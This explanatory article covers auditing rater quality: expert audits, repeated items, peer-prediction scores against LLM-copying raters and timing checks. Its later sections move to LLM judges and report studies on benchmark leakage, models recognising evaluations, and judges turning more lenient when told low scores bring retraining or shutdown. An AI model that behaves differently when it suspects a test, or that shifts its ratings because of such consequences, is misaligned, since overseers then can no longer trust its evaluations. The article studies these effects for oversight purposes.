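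The 54.5% in the table would look very low as an accuracy score, even though the rater took full care. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference items often have no true label. It therefore makes sense to have several experts judge each item independently and compare the rater's agreement with them to their agreement with one another. If experts match one another 75% of the time and the rater matches them 72%, the rater is nearly as consistent with the experts as another expert would be. When both answers are equally common, these figures correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 and 0.44.

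When experts disagree on an item, the requester can give partial credit rather than drop it, because dropping such items would turn the audit back into a set of clear gold items. If three of five experts prefer the first response, a rater who chose it earns 0.6 of a point and one who chose the other earns 0.4.

Written reasons can help separate a mistake from a difference in taste. Preferring the shorter of two accurate answers is defensible, but choosing a response without noticing its false date is an error. Writing a reason for every item takes time, and a rater can get a chatbot to do it. The requester could save some of that time by asking only about disputed items after the audit, when the rater can no longer change the answer.

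### Repeated items

A cheaper check is to show a rater the same item twice and see whether the answers match. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls this self-consistency monitoring. In its model, the two answers match with probability

½ + θ(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time. It takes about 110 repeated items to tell these two raters apart, compared with about 190 audited items when preferences are clear and 33,000 when they are close.

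The paper finds that repeated items outperform expert audits over a wide range of sample sizes, particularly when most choices are close. But this result is calculated from real datasets using assumed values of δ. The model also uses the same δ for every item, while people probably change their minds more often about close choices. If so, the advantage when most choices are close is smaller than the paper suggests.

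Repeated items detect guessing but not consistent mistakes. A rater who always picks the longer response will match their own answers perfectly, and one who always copies the same model will usually come close. Swapping the order of the responses the second time will catch someone who always picks the first. Repeated items can wrongly flag honest raters who find two responses equally good, or who have since learned to apply the criteria better. A rater who recognises the repeat can remember their earlier answer, so the second showing has some of the same weaknesses as a gold item.

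This method needs no expert, but it does cost money. In their paper on *DialCrowd 2.0*, a toolkit for collecting data about dialogue systems, Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) point out that repeated items and gold items both make the requester pay for work it already has.

### Agreement with other raters

Many requesters already collect several answers to each item, so they can check how often each rater agrees with the others. The toolkit by Huynh and colleagues, for example, calculates Cohen's kappa between each worker and the others who did the same task. A low value often comes from someone who answers at random, but it can also come from an honest rater with unusual taste or an expert among beginners. High agreement doesn't prove quality either. Klie and colleagues cite research that found errors in leading datasets despite high agreement.

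When some raters copy answers from the same language model, they can agree with their colleagues more often than honest raters do. In the earlier figures, raters working alone are 72% accurate and the model is 80% accurate. If 30% of raters copy the model, two copiers always agree, a copier and an honest rater agree 63.2% of the time, and two honest raters agree 59.7% of the time. On average, copiers agree with their colleagues 74% of the time and honest raters 61%. A requester that removed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly remove honest ones, which would raise the remaining copiers' agreement further.

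*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that corrects for this. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for answers that help predict other people's answers. The requester has a language model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the requester measures how often two raters agree on the same question and subtracts how often their answers to two different questions match.

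If a rater copies the model exactly, their answer is the same throughout the group. They agree with a colleague just as often across different questions as on the same one, so their score is zero. Honest raters sometimes notice the same fault the model missed, so they agree more often on the same question. In the example above, two honest raters agree 59.7% of the time on the same question and 53.5% of the time across different ones, for a score of about six points. With the corrected score, honest raters now score higher than copiers, but the difference is small, so measuring it takes many shared questions.

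Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 comparisons between language model responses, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific. The data didn't show who had cheated, so the researchers treated all the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer.

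The results use AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the AUC that each method fell to or below in the worst tenth of the simulations.

| Method | Average AUC | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement corrected for chance, but not for the model | 0.70 | 0.43 |
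| Agreement corrected for the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

This is a substantial improvement, but an AUC of 0.85 still means that the cheat scores higher in about one pair out of seven. Some real raters scored below the average for cheats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these raters may also have cheated, or may have received difficult questions. Because of the base-rate problem, a low score is a better reason to review a rater's work than to remove the rater.

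The method also works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheating raters. With a different model, the copied answers often still shared much information with human answers, which can earn a copier some credit. The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all much older than the chatbots available to raters in 2026. Their evidence also covers only simple cheating. A rater who works out an answer and then blends it with the model's might go undetected. Zhang and colleagues say that detecting this could require substantial checking against known answers, so the requester would again need experts.

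Collusion is a more general problem for peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, proves that its method penalises a participant who deceives alone, but its theorems do not cover collusion.

### Response times

Response times are easy to collect. DialCrowd 2.0 flags work that took more than two standard deviations above or below the average time. If times followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag nearly 5% of honest work, and half of the flagged work would be flagged for being slow. Real times often have a long tail, which can make the rule useless for catching people who rush. If the average is 60 seconds and the standard deviation is 35, the lower limit is −10 seconds, so the rule can't flag anyone for being too fast.

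A worker's total time can also hide which parts they rushed. Pei and Yue (2022), in *Security Protection and Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, recommend tracking each small part of a task. Someone who spends 50 seconds on the first line of a ten-line dialogue and one second on each of the other nine takes 59 seconds in total, which may look normal. They also describe workers who take plenty of time but still do poor work, and others who are careful on some tasks and rush through the rest. Timing can't identify the first group, and an average may miss the second.

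A requester can look for raters who recognise gold items by comparing how long each rater spends on gold and ordinary items. The items may differ in length or difficulty, so the requester should use other raters' times on the same items as a baseline. If most people take 40 seconds on gold items and 50 on ordinary ones, someone who takes 60 on gold and 30 on ordinary items can probably tell them apart. But that person may still be doing the ordinary work well, as workers did when Checco and colleagues marked the gold items for them. The comparison also misses anyone who waits before submitting, or who pastes every item into a chatbot and so takes about as long on both kinds.

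A requester can use these signals to decide whose work to audit more closely, as long as it doesn't treat the audited items as a random sample. Suppose it flags raters who did 10% of the work and takes half of its audited items from them. Accuracy in the audit is 70% for flagged raters and 88% for the others. The simple average of 79% is too low, because flagged work makes up half of the audit but only a tenth of the dataset. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 88%, or 86.2%.

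## When the rater is itself a language model

Language models now do much of the rating that requesters used to pay people for. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that working systems use them to score responses for preference learning, moderate content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

Developers often choose a judge by its score on items with known answers. RewardBench, for example, is a public set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model gets an item right if it prefers the better one. Published pass marks for judges, like those for human raters, seem to be rare. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends checking judges' scores against answers of known quality or a small set of human ratings. It also warns that as models replace human annotators, nobody may collect the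 human ratings needed for comparison.

### Which causes carry over

A judge model isn't paid, so it can't earn more by rushing through unchecked items. If it rates each item in a separate request with no memory of the others, it also can't count how often a gold item appears. Other causes of the screening gap still apply to judge models.

When a developer tests many combinations of model and instructions and keeps the best, the winner's score tends to overstate its accuracy because it is partly luck. Suppose 20 combinations are all 80% accurate, and the developer tests each on 100 items. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 87% on average. Combinations tested on the same items tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real overestimate is usually smaller. The developer can remove this overestimate by testing the winner again on new items and using that score instead.

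Test items in a model's training data have the same effect as answers leaked to people. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few examples from a benchmark and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their answer options and correct answers. These were general benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how often models have memorised tests for judges.

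A memorised test could affect many requesters at once, because every copy of the model has had the same training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, including all 100 that leaked. Its reported score is 90% and its Anti-Hack score is 80%. But the model would probably have got many of the leaked items right anyway, so 80% is a lower limit. Its score on the 900 items that did not leak, 88.9%, is a better estimate if those items are about as hard as the leaked ones.

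Changing the items helps for a while. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark that altered items from RewardBench, but notes that the altered versions may also end up in training data over time. A requester's own unpublished gold items are safer.

Unrepresentative test items are as much of a problem for models as for people. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven judges kept their verdicts when a small edit didn't affect the quality being judged, and changed them when it did. The judges scored 0.945 for stability under harmless edits, but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that mattered. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. A judge could therefore do well on gold items with obvious faults and still miss subtle faults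 in ordinary work.

### Recognising a test when asked

Human raters may take more care when they know that an item counts. A model can show the same pattern only if it can tell a test from ordinary use, does so without being asked, and changes its ratings as a result. The evidence is strongest for the first condition.

Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this ability systematically, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Nine leading models read transcripts from a set of 1,000, drawn from 61 sources, and classified them as tests or real use. The best AUC, which measures how well a model separates test transcripts from real ones, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. An AUC of 0.5 is again guesswork.

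Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute repeated the exercise with newer models and a new collection of 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone wanted the answer for a real task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model had the highest AUC in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

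The choice of questions and transcripts affects these figures. Using the same questions for every model, as Needham and colleagues did, lowered the AUC by up to 0.08 for some models. The models were also less likely to classify a real conversation as a test if one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the responses. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 between the two studies is therefore weak evidence of progress. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with openly available weights. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714.

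Gold items in rating work could be harder for a model to recognise than benchmark tasks. Li and colleagues compared benchmark tasks with real chats and coding sessions, and the two groups often differ in wording and purpose. A well-made gold item has the same instructions and format as the items around it, though a very clear case could still stand out.

### Recognising a test without being asked

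Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. Researchers usually look for unprompted detection by searching the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models that came across warnings or restrictions during tasks, both in a safety test and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Models do recognise some tests unprompted, but they also mistake some real work for a test.

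Other tests seem harder to recognise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its model mentioned tests about as often in safety tests as on prompts from ordinary use, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Research on models' internal activity supports that warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared what models wrote with the output of a probe, a tool meant to detect signs of test recognition inside the model. The probe's score for a prompt did not predict whether the model would mention a test, and it did no better than a probe pointed in a random direction. Some models almost never mentioned tests.

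The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Using evidence from the model's internals, a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These figures count only cases where treating the situation as a test affected a choice, so they can't be compared with the detection rates above. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much.

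Tests are also likely to become less convincing to newer models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test them.

### Whether ratings change

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

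All six models also did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, but the result is a reason to doubt that models always do better in tests. If a rater showed the same pattern, its screening gap would be negative.

In these tasks, the model had to work out how to behave. A rating prompt normally states the criteria, which leaves less room to misjudge what the test is for, so the effect on ratings could be smaller. Nayan and colleagues also found only weak links between how well a model detects tests and how it behaves, with just one of 15 correlations significant.

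The closest experiment on rating is *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026). Three judge models labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The baseline gave no context. The other three added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of people.

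The judges tended to be more lenient when they were told about these consequences. In the largest change that Gupta and colleagues highlight, one judge called 23.3% of borderline harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%, when it was told that high scores would lead to wider use. That information might have been expected to make it stricter.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across two safety benchmarks, but their detailed tables don't seem to support those figures. Averaging the tables' results for the same two benchmarks gives shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points, although all nine combinations of judge and message still shift towards leniency.

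Leniency can also correct mistakes. One judge wrongly called 10.0% of the first benchmark's safe responses unsafe at baseline, and 7.3% with the message about retraining. If the correct label for every borderline response is "unsafe", the three judges' overall accuracy on that benchmark fell by only one to two points.

Gupta and colleagues also searched one judge's reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. This is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably come up sometimes in discussions of dangerous chemicals. The search may have missed some of the reasoning.

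The experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can change when a sentence of context describes what will happen to the model that wrote the responses. It did not tell the judges that their own ratings were being tested, or compare gold items with ordinary work. No published study seems to have shown that a model's ratings change because it recognises a test.

### Rating the same items twice

This is easier to test with a model than with people, because a model can rate the same item in two separate requests with no memory of its first answer. The requester can take random items from ordinary work, get expert reference answers, and present each item once as part of a qualification test and once as ordinary work.

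Suppose a model rates 400 items in both settings, with these results:

| | Right as ordinary work | Wrong as ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Right as a test | 310 | 30 |
| Wrong as a test | 10 | 50 |

The model is 85% accurate when the items look like a test and 80% accurate when the same items look like ordinary work. Easy items therefore can't explain the gap, and a memorised answer would normally help in both settings.

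To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the requester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 40 items on which the model was right in one setting and wrong in the other. If presentation made no difference, these should split roughly evenly. With b items right only as a test and c right only as ordinary work, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

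Using the same items twice also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error for the five-point gap is about 3.1 points. With a different set of 400 items in each setting, it would be about 5.3 points, too wide to rule out a gap of zero. The requester would need nearly 1,200 items in each setting to match the paired test's precision.

Many models give slightly different answers each time they run, so some ratings will change even when the presentation stays the same. The requester can measure this by running each version twice. These random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they are unlikely to produce a split of 30 to 10.

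A requester choosing between several judges should run the test on each one. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* found that judges responded in opposite directions to context about other agents, and that averaging their ratings could hide such disagreements. If one judge does five points better on a test than in real work and another does five points worse, their average gap is zero.

The main weakness of the paired test is that the model may recognise the "ordinary" version as a test too. Suppose it treats every test version as a test, along with 60% of the ordinary versions. It then treats the two versions differently for only 40% of items. If the accuracy gap comes from recognition, a measured gap of five points would correspond to a real gap of 5 / 0.4, or 12.5 points. If the model recognised every ordinary version as a test, the measured gap would be zero whatever the real gap was.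 The requester can't correct for this by counting how often the model mentions a test, because models often recognise tests without saying so.

Reusing real work makes the ordinary version more convincing. OpenAI tried something similar by having models continue anonymized real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models detected an evaluation about as often in these replays as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. But OpenAI cautions that for agents, which use software tools, errors in the simulated tool responses can reveal the replay. Most rating tasks need no simulated tools, so they should be easier to replay. The requester can copy the instructions, format and surrounding items exactly from live work.

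Even an exact copy can become outdated, because the model and the mix of ordinary items can both change. A requester therefore still needs to audit random samples of the model's ratings from live use.
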